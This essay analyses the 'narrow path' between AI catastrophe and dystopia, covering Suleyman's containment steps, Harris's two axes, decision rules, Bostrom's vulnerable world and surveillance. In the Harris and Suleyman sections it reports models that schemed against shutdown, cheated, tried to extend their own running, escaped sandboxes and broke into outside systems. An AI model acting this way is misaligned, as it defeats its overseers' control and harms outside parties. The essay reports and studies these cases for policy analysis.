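# Is a narrow path between AI catastrophe and dystopia an actionable policy?

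## What is the narrow path, and who calls for it?

The "narrow path" is the course that, on one widely repeated view, governments and companies must take between two dangers from artificial intelligence. The first is catastrophe, in which dangerous abilities reach so many people that someone eventually uses them to do harm on a vast scale. The second is dystopia, in which the controls against that harm become a form of rule that people can no longer overthrow. The best-known advocates are Mustafa Suleyman, a British entrepreneur who heads Microsoft's AI division, and Tristan Harris, an American technologist who became known as a critic of social media. They use almost the same words for somewhat different fears, and the campaign group ControlAI uses the name for a plan that addresses a different danger from either of theirs.

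Several terms recur throughout the debate. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one in 2026. Training fixes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can watch how customers use the model and cut them off. If the developer instead publishes the weights, the model has open weights. Anyone can then download it, run it in private and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to actors whom nobody can supervise. It can happen through open weights, through theft, or because models get cheaper to reproduce every year. The dystopia in this debate is authoritarian control, meaning power over people, through surveillance or a monopoly of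 AI, that they can no longer check or remove.

### The dilemma in *The Coming Wave*

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, the AI company that Google later bought, and helped start another, Inflection AI, in 2022. In 2023 he published his argument in *The Coming Wave*, a book written with Michael Bhaskar. They argue from the history of technology that the state faces a dilemma, and the publisher asks in its summary whether anyone can "forge a narrow path between catastrophe and dystopia".

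The reasoning starts from the observation that almost every basic technology, from the plough to the telephone, became cheaper and easier to use and then spread widely. Suleyman calls this a "seemingly immutable law" in an excerpt from *The Coming Wave* on the website of the bookseller Porchlight Books (2024). He expects it to hold for AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things), the two technologies that make up his coming wave.

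As a technology spreads, its makers lose control over how people use it. Edison built the phonograph so that people could record their thoughts, and was horrified when most of them wanted to play music. Nobel meant his explosives for mines and railways. The more people who can copy and adapt a tool, the harder it is to predict what they will do with it, and the more powerful the tool, the more harm they can do. Suleyman thinks the spread of AI and synthetic biology could let a wide range of bad actors cause disruption or outright catastrophe. He expects people to be living with engineered pathogens and autonomous weapons soon, and a small group could use either to do damage that once took an army.

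A government that believes this and wants to be certain of stopping every such attacker has a reason to watch everybody. Inspectors and satellites can find the large plants needed to enrich uranium, but a person with a downloaded model and a DNA printer looks like everybody else. The danger of dystopia therefore grows out of the danger of catastrophe, even if rulers are frightened rather than wicked. AI also makes surveillance cheaper, since the same tools that empower the attacker can sort through camera footage and private messages.

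Suleyman argues that giving up the technology is no way out either, because societies without its benefits are "exposed and precarious". In a passage that the website Principus reproduces, he describes the remaining course as one between "techno-authoritarian dystopia" and "openness-induced catastrophe". He says the chances of getting through shrink as the technology becomes cheaper and more pervasive. That claim makes his call urgent, but not every advocate of caution would accept its implication that waiting is risky.

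The first step is the most open to doubt. Ploughs and telephones spread because nearly everyone wanted them to. But only nine states have acquired nuclear weapons in eight decades, though these were about as foundational as any technology of the last century, so the "almost" in Suleyman's law has to allow for an important exception. AI resembles the bomb in some respects and the telephone in others. Training a frontier model is like enriching uranium, because it takes data centres that few organisations can afford, but copying a trained model takes only a download. The law therefore looks strong for models whose weights are already out, and much weaker for the next frontier model before its release.

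Suleyman calls what is missing "containment". Suleyman (2025), in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave*, defines it as an "overarching ability" to keep technologies in check and, where necessary, shut them down, during development or after deployment. This means combining technical, legal and social measures to keep powerful technologies under meaningful human control. The definition is broad enough to cover both an off switch in a laboratory and a state's power to stop an invention from spreading at all. It doesn't specify who would hold this power, which someone worried about dystopia would want to see in safe hands. Early in the book, Suleyman writes that containing the wave appears impossible, but by the end he holds that it must be possible and offers ten steps toward it.

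In the closing pages, Suleyman describes the path as a track in fog with a drop on either side. It "must be walked forever from here on out", he writes, and "all it takes is one misstep to tumble into the abyss". This is rhetoric, but taken literally it means that any constant yearly risk of a misstep eventually makes a fall almost certain. If the risk were one per cent each year, whatever happened in the years before, the chance of still being on the path after a century would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, and it would keep falling toward zero. Staying on the path is a workable goal only if the yearly risk keeps shrinking fast enough, or if people can recover from some missteps, so a policy would have to aim at one or the other.

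The book brought the phrase to a wide public. In *AI's Wave*, a review for the journal *Issues in Science and Technology*, Mitcham and Fuchs found the book informative and bold but "ultimately unsatisfying".

Suleyman has since moved closer to the technology he warned about. He joined Microsoft in 2024 as chief executive of Microsoft AI. In a reorganisation in March 2026, he gave up direct charge of Copilot, the company's AI assistant, to put all his energy into what he called "our Superintelligence efforts", according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push*. Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that outdoes the best humans at every task. The Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026) reported in November that Microsoft believes it can build one that people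 can control.

He has kept up the warnings. In September 2026 he called on the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety, which in his view would mean telling third parties how capable their models are, according to Herrera's *‘Now's the time’ for top labs to coordinate on safety* (2026) in *Fortune*. The same month Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that requires its models to accept human intervention and shutdown, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft’s AI boss warns we’re ‘crossing a threshold’*. At the start of December, still in the post, he was urging companies to stop developing models that they cannot align or control, as International Business Times' *If AI cannot be aligned with humans, companies should stop building it* (2026) reported. To align a model is to make its goals and conduct match what people intend. "If we can't align it we should not build it", he told Axios,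 as quoted in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026).

Suleyman can fear a technology and also build it without contradicting himself. His 2023 book places the responsibility on technologists "more than anyone else". But the condition he now attaches to building concerns a model that escapes its developers' control, while the dilemma in the book was mostly about people who misuse a working tool and people who watch everyone else in order to stop them. A perfectly aligned model that obeys whoever holds it would not resolve that dilemma.

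### Harris's two axes

Harris presented a second version of the narrow path at the TED conference in Vancouver on 9 April 2025. He is a co-founder of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology and had warned about social media at TED eight years earlier. In *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) applies a lesson from social media to AI. He argues that people talked about what social media made possible, such as a voice for everyone, but ignored what its incentives made probable. Companies that earned money from attention were always likely to reward endless scrolling and division. He wants people to ask what AI's incentives make probable before its effects are known.

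He starts with the amount of power at stake. He borrows a comparison from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who likens advanced AI to a country of geniuses in a data centre. He then asks how society should distribute that power, and draws two axes. Along the horizontal axis, which he labels "Let It Rip", power spreads to individuals, businesses, scientists and developing countries. This means publishing the models, deregulating, and letting every sixteen-year-old download the latest one. Along the vertical axis, which he labels "Lock It Down", power gathers in a few trusted hands under heavy regulation, much as with defence contractors or dangerous biology laboratories.

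Harris argues that "Let It Rip" probably ends in chaos, because nothing ties AI's power to responsibility. He lists floods of deepfakes, a surge in fraud, attacks on critical infrastructure and "dangerous new things with biology". "Lock It Down" probably ends in dystopia, because the few who hold the technology gain unprecedented wealth and power, and an authoritarian state among them could use it to watch and control its whole population. He observes that people who favour either direction prefer not to discuss where it leads. His alternative is "something like a narrow path", on which AI's power "is matched with responsibility at every level".

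Harris's account is close to Suleyman's dilemma, and in both the demand for control arises as a response to disorder, but their differences matter when choosing a policy. Harris's chaos is much broader than Suleyman's catastrophe. It includes a wave of scams, which a society can live through and answer with better laws, whereas a man-made pandemic may allow no second attempt. A government that tightened control at every sign of chaos would therefore act far more often than one that waited for signs of catastrophe. Harris's dystopia is also broader, since it includes a private monopoly. Suleyman's fear of overbearing surveillance gives little reason to oppose a licensing scheme that leaves frontier AI to three or four approved companies and spies on nobody, but Harris's chart places that scheme far along the axis toward dystopia.

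Because Harris uses two axes, a society can move toward chaos and dystopia at the same time, though he does not draw out this consequence. If there were only a single scale, every move away from chaos would be a move toward dystopia. For example, a society could have capable open models on every laptop while a government or a company had sole control of a far stronger system. It would then suffer both the frauds and the surveillance, a combination that is hard to imagine if we picture a ridge with a drop on each side.

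Harris says the whole scheme assumes that people can control AI's power, and he doubts that they can. In April 2025 he cited frontier models that had lied and schemed when told they would be shut down, cheated when they were losing a game, and tried to modify their own code to run for longer. Much of this evidence came from tests that researchers had set up to look for such conduct, so it showed what the models could do more clearly than how often they would do it. In July 2026, according to TechRadar, experimental OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity evaluations got around the restrictions meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to attack an outside organisation. Neither axis covers this kind of loss of control, which can happen to a careless hobbyist or in even the best-guarded laboratory.

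Harris argues that the race to build such systems is difficult to stop but not inevitable, and he cites the nuclear test ban and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. He asks people everywhere to see the present course as unacceptable and to commit themselves to seeking another. He names some first measures, including product liability, but he mainly emphasizes shared knowledge. Once everyone knows that everyone else thinks the course is insane, he argues, the rational choice is to coordinate on a different path, "even if we don't know what it is yet", as he admits. The talk is therefore a call to look for the path and does not set out the steps along it.

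### A plan with the same name

In October 2024, six months before Harris's talk, ControlAI's staff published a long document with nearly the same title, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024). They describe it as their best attempt at a comprehensive plan to deal with the risk that AI drives humanity extinct. Harris and ControlAI are on friendly terms, and the published text of the talk lists another ControlAI page among its resources. Readers could easily assume that the plan supplies the details the talk leaves out.

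*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, aims to prevent superintelligence that nobody can control, which is a different problem from Suleyman's. It sets out conditions for avoiding such superintelligence and policies to enforce them, including an international system of oversight. Its main concern is extinction, which it proposes to prevent through strong controls, rather than the small group with a cheap and powerful tool in Suleyman's first step. Nor is the plan organised around a balance between openness and control. It is fair to ask whether its controls could themselves become oppressive, but the title does not show that Miotti and colleagues set out to solve Suleyman's dilemma.

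### From the picture to a decision

Most people would probably agree that AI policy should avoid both catastrophe and dystopia, but they can still disagree about a particular policy. US Senator Bernie Sanders has put forward a bill that would ban superintelligence, create a federal Department of AI and pause advanced development until guidelines are in place, according to the Los Angeles Times. One legislator who believes in the narrow path could vote for the bill to help prevent catastrophe, while another who believes in it could vote against the bill because a department that decides who may build advanced AI is a big step toward "Lock It Down".

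A developer that has finished training a model also faces both dangers when it decides whether to publish the weights. Publishing them may arm someone whom nobody can supervise, while keeping them secret adds to the power of the few who already hold the strongest systems. Suleyman has concluded that he should build toward superintelligence at Microsoft, provided people can control it. ControlAI has concluded that others must stop him and everyone else until far stronger safeguards exist. Both can claim to be on the narrow path, which leaves open what someone who accepts the idea would do differently in practice.

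## What must a policy specify, and what do these calls specify?

Legislators who accept the narrow path also need a decision rule, which tells a particular person what to do when a particular thing happens. A complete rule answers six questions:

1. Who decides? A named person or body must have both the duty and the legal power to act.
2. What do they measure? Two honest observers should get roughly the same reading.
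3. At what level must they act? This level is the trigger, and people should set it in advance, because once the event has happened someone will always have a reason to dispute it.
4. What do they do when the reading reaches that level?
5. Who can stop them if they abuse the power?
6. When does the measure end?

Any safety rule needs a decision-maker, a measurement, a trigger and an action. If a policy also aims to avoid dystopia, it is just as important that someone can challenge the powers it grants and that those powers expire. Otherwise, a government can keep an emergency power permanently.

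A useful policy doesn't have to answer all six questions. A government can fund research, for example, without waiting for a trigger. But its policies as a whole need to include a rule for tightening control and a rule for loosening it. Otherwise, the advice to steer between two dangers gives no practical guidance.

### A river authority between flood and drought

Suppose a river authority runs a dam above a town. The town floods if the reservoir is too full when a storm arrives, and the taps run dry if it is too empty when a drought begins. The advice to keep the water neither too high nor too low is sound, but it is too vague to operate a dam with.

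The engineers therefore use their records to set the limits. The reservoir holds 100 million cubic metres. The worst storm they plan for brings 30 million more than the river below the dam can safely carry away, so they want no more than 70 million in the reservoir. The worst drought they plan for uses up 40 million more than the river brings in, so they want at least 40 million. Between those levels the duty engineer runs the dam as usual. Above 70 million she must open the gates. Below 40 million the authority must ration water, and it stops rationing once the reservoir has stayed above 50 million for two weeks. The gap between 40 and 50 million keeps the authority from imposing and lifting restrictions every few days. Anyone can read the gauge online, a farmer who thinks the rationing is unfair can go to court, and each rationing order lapses after 60 days unless the elected council renews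 it.

The vague, two-sided advice is now a rule with all six parts. The arithmetic also shows when no such rule is possible. If the worst storm brought 70 million instead of 30 million, the ceiling would drop to 30 million, below the floor of 40 million, and no water level would protect the town from both dangers. The authority would then have to build a bigger dam or accept more of one risk.

An AI regulator would still need to choose levels, but choosing them would be harder. It has no long record of past disasters to consult, and no single measurement could cover both a pathogen in a garage and a government that spies on its citizens.

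### Suleyman's ten steps

Suleyman ends *The Coming Wave* with an "outline plan" of ten steps toward containment, which work outward from computer code and DNA to international treaties. For the first, technical safety, he wants a research programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, tests before release, an off switch, and a law that makes companies spend a minimum share of their research budgets on safety. The second is audits, in which outsiders verify that the safety measures work, for instance by attacking a system to find its faults. The third is to use choke points to slow development while regulators and defences catch up. Governments can do this with advanced chips because a handful of companies dominate the supply.

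He asks critics of the technology to help build it (makers) and asks for companies that pursue goals besides profit (businesses). He wants governments to license advanced systems, hire their own experts, record harms, and tax capital more heavily to help people who lose their jobs. He also wants a treaty comparable to the nuclear treaties (alliances). The remaining steps are a culture in which engineers share their failures, a popular movement that presses for all this, and coherence, so that the measures support one another.

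In this table, "partly" marks a general answer, such as "governments", that someone would still have to make specific.

| Step | Who decides | Quantity | Level | Action | Check on abuse | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | partly | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Audits | no | partly | no | partly | no | no |
| Choke points | partly | no | no | yes | no | partly |
| Makers | partly | no | no | partly | no | no |
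| Businesses | partly | no | no | partly | partly | no |
| Government | partly | partly | no | yes | no | no |
| Alliances | yes | partly | no | partly | partly | no |
| Culture | no | no | no | partly | no | no |
| Movements | no | no | no | no | partly | no |
| Coherence | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Safety research is the best-specified measure because it comes with a spending floor. Scott Shapiro, who teaches law and philosophy at Yale, gives the floor as 20 per cent of research and development funds in a *Guardian* review that the blogger Picciano reposted. A government could check whether a company had spent that much. But the figure measures effort and does not depend on how dangerous a model is. A company could spend its 20 per cent, train a model that helps people make pathogens, and still comply. It would also have a reason to relabel ordinary product testing as safety research.

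Licensing comes closer to a real control. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), Suleyman cited aircraft as a success for "an extremely strict licensing regime." Aviation law would do well on all six questions, because regulators certify each type of aircraft against published standards, can ground it after a serious fault, answer to the courts, and lift the order once the maker has fixed the fault. Suleyman doesn't say what an AI model would have to do to lose its licence. He also suggested applying the reasoning behind export controls domestically, to limit who develops the most powerful AI. He doesn't specify the strong check or the clear ending that such a limit would need.

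His most concrete institution is the AI Audit Authority, a new regulator he proposes alongside the treaty. It would monitor developments against objective criteria and intervene no more than necessary. But he doesn't specify which findings would oblige anyone to hold back a model. Unless someone else has a duty to act on an alarming finding, the authority can only publish it.

Suleyman was more specific in September 2023, when the careers charity 80,000 Hours asked him on its podcast which commitments should become compulsory for AI companies. He named audits of the size of each company's latest model, a framework for harmful abilities such as coaching people to make biological weapons, and a ban on using models for electioneering. A regulator could measure a model's size, for example by the computing power used to train it, but he gave no threshold for action. He also said developers should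 be wary of models acting autonomously, without human oversight, and of recursive self-improvement, in which a model rewrites its own code and retrains itself. He promised to step back from both "when we do need to", which leaves him to decide when that is.

In July 2026 he endorsed a plan with more of the missing parts. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for a testing body like FINRA, the broker-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board. It would use capability benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier, and companies would at first volunteer those models for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, they could become compulsory for any model sold in the United States.

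The plan therefore has a decision-maker, a measurement and a timetable, but in Kahn's account no test result would block a release. It also sets no date for moving from voluntary to compulsory testing. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, asked for a precise roadmap for that move.

FINRA's history is a reason to want a check against inaction as well as overreach. According to Kahn, it gained the power to put a warning label on high-risk brokerages and labelled none in the first year. SLCG, a consultancy, found at least 13 that in its view deserved the label. SLCG isn't a neutral judge, since it advises firms that bring cases against brokers or defend them, but it is still striking that a regulator that depends on the industry for its income didn't label a single brokerage.

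A recent incident shows why the missing parts matter. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that one of its unreleased models had received conflicting instructions during internal testing about where to post a result. As Kahn recounts, the model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its closed environment to post the result on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. OpenAI paused deployment of the model and built new safeguards. Hassabis's 30 days are counted back from a release, so his tests might not have started yet. Suleyman's promise to step back from autonomy does apply, but it doesn't specify whether this was the time to do so, whether other companies should also have paused, or what would have allowed them to resume.

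### Harris's four measures

Harris calls his measures "basic steps" for getting onto the path. To avoid chaos, he would restrict manipulative AI companions for children and introduce product liability, so that developers pay for harm their products cause. To avoid dystopia, he would campaign worldwide against pervasive surveillance and strengthen whistleblower protections. The liability scores in this table include credit for what courts already do in other liability cases.

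| Measure | Who decides | Quantity | Level | Action | Check on abuse | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI companions for children | no | partly | no | partly | no | no |
| Product liability | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | partly |
| Opposition to pervasive surveillance | no | no | no | partly | partly | no |
| Whistleblower protection | partly | no | no | yes | partly | no |

Product liability comes closest to a full decision rule in either man's list. A court decides, the victim has to prove harm, the developer pays, and the losing side can appeal. Legislators would still have to choose the standard of proof and decide whether a developer who took care is also liable. But a court acts after the injury. That suits fraud and defective chatbots, and the prospect of paying damages may make developers more careful beforehand. Liability offers much less protection against an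 engineered pandemic, because no company could pay for the damage.

Harris hopes liability will make open-source AI more responsible, but his talk also leaves open who should be liable. Suppose a stranger downloads an open model, strips out its safeguards and uses it to rob people. If the original developer has to pay, fewer developers will publish their weights, and power will become concentrated in the companies that keep theirs private. If only the stranger has to pay, the victims will rarely find him. Legislators have to accept more of one danger or the other, and the principle that power should come with responsibility doesn't settle which.

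Limits on companions are a sensible consumer protection, but Harris names no age and no test of manipulation, and such limits would do little to prevent catastrophe. Opposition to pervasive surveillance bears directly on dystopia, but every government that watches its citizens will claim that its programme is limited. Whistleblower protection may be more useful than its scores suggest. Harris notes that insiders at AI companies have given up millions of dollars in stock options to speak out. If they could speak without losing the money, regulators would hear sooner about dangerous models and abuses of power. Although whistleblower protection isn't itself a rule about what AI companies may do, it would help others apply such a rule.

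Harris calls the measures against chaos "simple, uncontroversial", which helps to explain why they settle few of the disputed questions. People who disagree about open weights or licences can all support limits on AI companions without changing their positions.

### The reviewers' objections

Mitcham and Fuchs accept that the danger is serious but find many of Suleyman's proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". Their main example is his Apollo programme for safety. They borrow the economist Richard R. Nelson's distinction between the moon and the ghetto. The United States could put a man on the moon with enough money and engineers, but it couldn't raise people out of poverty in the same way. They think an international safety programme would be the second sort of problem. This seems right about the politics, such as deciding who may press an off switch, but too sweeping about the research,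 since engineers can find out whether the switch works.

They also ask who should do all this. Suleyman writes constantly of what "we" must do, and they point out that "we" variously means him and his co-author, AI researchers, the West and all of humanity. His proposal therefore lacks the identified decision-maker that a decision rule needs. They doubt that any country or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI projects everywhere, though they grant that lawmakers in Europe and the United States had begun attempting something like his steps for governments and alliances.

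Other reviewers focus on whether the steps are feasible. Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, writing for Air University, calls most of them, if not all, "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the bureaucracy and cost involved. Joshua Huminski, in Diplomatic Courier, finds them generally sensible but expects domestic politics and rivalry between states to defeat them. He was writing in October 2023, when the US House of Representatives had no Speaker and Congress could barely pass a budget. These worries are reasonable, but feasibility is separate from content. Even if a parliament adopted "coherence" unanimously, officials would do nothing differently, because the word doesn't specify any action.

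In his *Guardian* review, Shapiro complains that Suleyman doesn't explain why companies would divert a fifth of their research money from the race to market. A legal minimum would largely answer this, since it would bind every competitor in the country, though not those abroad. Shapiro also argues that a ban on AI in political advertising would violate the US First Amendment, which protects free speech. Suleyman partly avoids this problem in the interview with 80,000 Hours, where he says that the big providers should at least forbid electioneering in their terms of service. Companies can do that without a law, but the ban would then be voluntary.

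Shapiro's objections to the treaty are harder to answer. He finds no indication of how anyone would enforce it. According to Picciano's copy of the review, he also quotes Suleyman as accepting that stopping proliferation means "real censorship, possibly beyond national borders", and says he doesn't like the sound of it. The missing check on abuse matters most here, because someone would have to decide what people in other countries may read or publish. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that the misuse of centralised power is an "equally bad" threat, and readers who agree will want to know who could overrule the censor.

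### How far does "it is only an agenda" answer them?

Suleyman anticipates much of this criticism. In a passage that Mitcham and Fuchs quote, he admits that "there is no functional 'we' here" and proposes to build one, which is the purpose of his call for movements. He writes in the first chapter of *The Coming Wave* that nobody yet has a watertight plan, and hopes only that the book "hints at how" containment might work. In an interview with Heuer (2024) in *AI and society*, he said that containment will succeed only if everyone gets involved. He compared it to climate change, where he said the serious response began once ordinary people made it a priority. Despite his doubts, Worley reads the steps as a catalyst for further conversation.

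That is a fair defence against the charge of naivety. Few governments legislate before the public agrees that there is a problem, and a popular book can put licences and audits on the agenda even if it doesn't include a draft statute. Suleyman also knows from experience how hard it is to build a "we". He told 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues spent two years setting up an outside ethics board at Google, with nine independent members and no legal power to block anything. About half of the members left within a week, after protests over one conservative member's past remarks, and the company gave up. When the interviewer asked him for a realistic smaller step, he said he was "really stuck".

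The defence is weaker as an excuse for the empty columns in the table. Suleyman treats containment as a process that never ends, but the river authority's work never ends either, which is why its duty engineer needs standing instructions. An agenda should also help people choose when its items conflict. For example, tight control of chips allows more time to build defences, but it also gives more power to whoever controls the chips. Asking for coherence identifies this problem without resolving it. The gaps can be filled, since regulators and companies have written their own triggers and others have published fuller plans. But by Suleyman's own reasoning waiting is risky, so the trigger levels should have been among the first things to settle. Three years after the book appeared, he was backing a testing body that had not defined what counts as failing.

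## Is there a way between the two dangers at all?

The river authority could write its rule because the highest water level safe from flooding was above the lowest level safe from drought. If it had needed to plan for a much worse storm, no level would have been safe. Some technologies may put the whole world in that position, and then there would be no narrow path between the two dangers, however careful the policy.

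### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the fullest argument for this possibility. Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far through luck rather than care.

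Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would have made students wonder why, and some would have worked it out. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments would have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed offenders on the spot after a few cities had been destroyed.

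The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Even the best-governed countries still have murders. Second, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, human motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

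Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could devastate such a world.

| Vulnerability | How the disaster happens | Bostrom's example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs from glass, metal and a battery | Extremely effective policing in every country |
| Type 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something hugely destructive | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to reply | Strong global governance |
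| Type 2b | A great many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Strong global governance, sometimes with closer policing |
| Type 0 | A technology has a hidden risk that even well-coordinated people overlook | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone with access exercises it |

Suleyman's small group with a cheap and powerful tool is a Type 1 problem. The tool doesn't have to be very easy to use if it does enough damage. Bostrom thinks civilisation might survive if five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear bomb in a year, but probably wouldn't if they could make a pathogen that kills billions. He puts a race to build superintelligence under Type 2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. Policing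 individuals would do little to prevent such a race.

Bostrom considers gentler remedies for Type 1 and finds them too weak. Ending all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Restricting materials works for enriched uranium but not for batteries, and an open-weight AI model is more like a battery once people have downloaded it.

Changing people's motives would also help little. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a new technology would need one attacker or a hundred thousand to devastate civilisation. Suppose, for example, that the number needed is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, and so on. A residual of 1,000 people covers three of these ranges and a residual of 500 still covers 2.7,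 so the risk falls by only a tenth. Halving a residual of a million people lowers the risk by a twentieth.

### The freedom tag

That leaves policing, and Bostrom describes what enough of it might look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the video and sound in real time, identifying what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and AI watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system would take less than 1 per cent of world output, and it might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

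He passes no overall judgement on whether anyone should build this, but he acknowledges the dangers. Despots could use it to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on everyone. If a pernicious ideology took control of a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", since the rulers might never let anyone try an alternative.

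Bostrom thinks that waiting until the dangerous technology appears might be too late, because the warning could come only hours or days ahead, while the surveillance system would take years to build. A government could therefore build it early and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to switch the system on. To reduce the risk, he suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system operates, and showing each official only the information needed for a decision. He adds that building the system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

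If Bostrom is right about some technology, there is no middle course for it. Suppose anyone could release a pathogen that kills billions, and one person in ten million wanted to. Among eight billion people, that would be 800 attackers. Police who caught 99 per cent of them would still miss eight, so people would die in the pandemic despite living under extraordinary surveillance. To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 800, the police would need to reduce the chance of missing each one to about one in 80,000. Moderate surveillance would therefore be useless against this danger. The remaining hope would be to make near-total surveillance accountable to the people being watched, which is much harder than building a compromise.

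Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His argument therefore leaves room for a narrow path through most technologies, but it means that nobody can promise one through all of them.

### Is the remedy a catastrophe too?

Long before Bostrom's paper, the economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, that lasting tyranny should count as a global catastrophe. Totalitarian governments in Russia, Germany, China and elsewhere killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Caplan argues that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power and used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants.

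In extracts posted on Econlib (2005) while he was writing the chapter, Caplan points out that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Hitler's Reich lasted less than thirteen years, and Soviet killing fell greatly after Stalin's death. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. His answer depends on succession, because a totalitarian regime outlasts its founder only if the successors keep the faith. As long as freer countries exist, the regime has to expose those successors to demoralising foreign influences or fall dangerously behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals and would not face this dilemma, so Caplan sees any movement toward world government as the great political danger.

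In the finished chapter, which he quotes on Econlib (2008), Caplan guesses that there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He says he has never lost sleep over this, but suggests that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the excuse for creating such a government. His explanation of why tyrannies end is more useful than the number. If every country has to join the same system of control, as Bostrom's remedy for Type 1 seems to require, nobody is left outside to show that people can live differently. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists external force, internal resistance and drifting values as the causes that ended past regimes, and warns that future technology may help rulers overcome them.

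Some direct replies to Bostrom make a similar point. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay also posted on the forum, concludes that a powerful global government would probably increase overall existential risk (the risk of extinction or permanent ruin). In the forum's debate on the essay, one participant doubted that any familiar kind of government would use mass surveillance to stop a deadly pandemic without doing greater harm afterwards. They also suggested that really good vaccines might make the surveillance unnecessary. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) was sceptical that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and wary of relying too much on governance.

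These objections are strongest against building the system early, when nobody knows whether the technology it guards against will ever exist. They would be weaker if a Type 1 technology had arrived and no vaccine or other defence was ready, because a government that refused to act would then also be risking everyone's lives.

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who edited the 2008 book with Bostrom, proposes another approach in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He suggests mapping how technologies depend on one another, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that people can identify dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. He compares the mapmaker to a car mechanic, who can find a fault without knowing every detail of every part. With such a map, a government might not have to watch everybody. But the mapmakers would face Szilard's problem, because a map good enough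 to help regulators avoid a cheap weapon would also show an attacker where to look.

### A single line from safety to liberty

The dangers of catastrophe and dystopia can rise together, as Harris's two axes allow. The common picture of a line with safety at one end and liberty at the other is therefore misleading. It puts the narrow path somewhere in the middle and assumes that every gain in safety reduces liberty.

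One way this could happen, Ćirković suggests, is that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, so that harsh controls create some of the people they are supposed to catch. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She watches Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

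A novel can illustrate how this might happen, but not how often it does. The effect on the total danger may also be small. Doubling the residual from 1,000 people to 2,000 would raise the Type 1 risk by only about a tenth, by the same arithmetic that limits the benefit of halving it. Bostrom gives a better-supported reason to worry. The bloodiest wars depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their populations. Stronger control at home could therefore make conflict between states more dangerous, even if it prevented terrorism.

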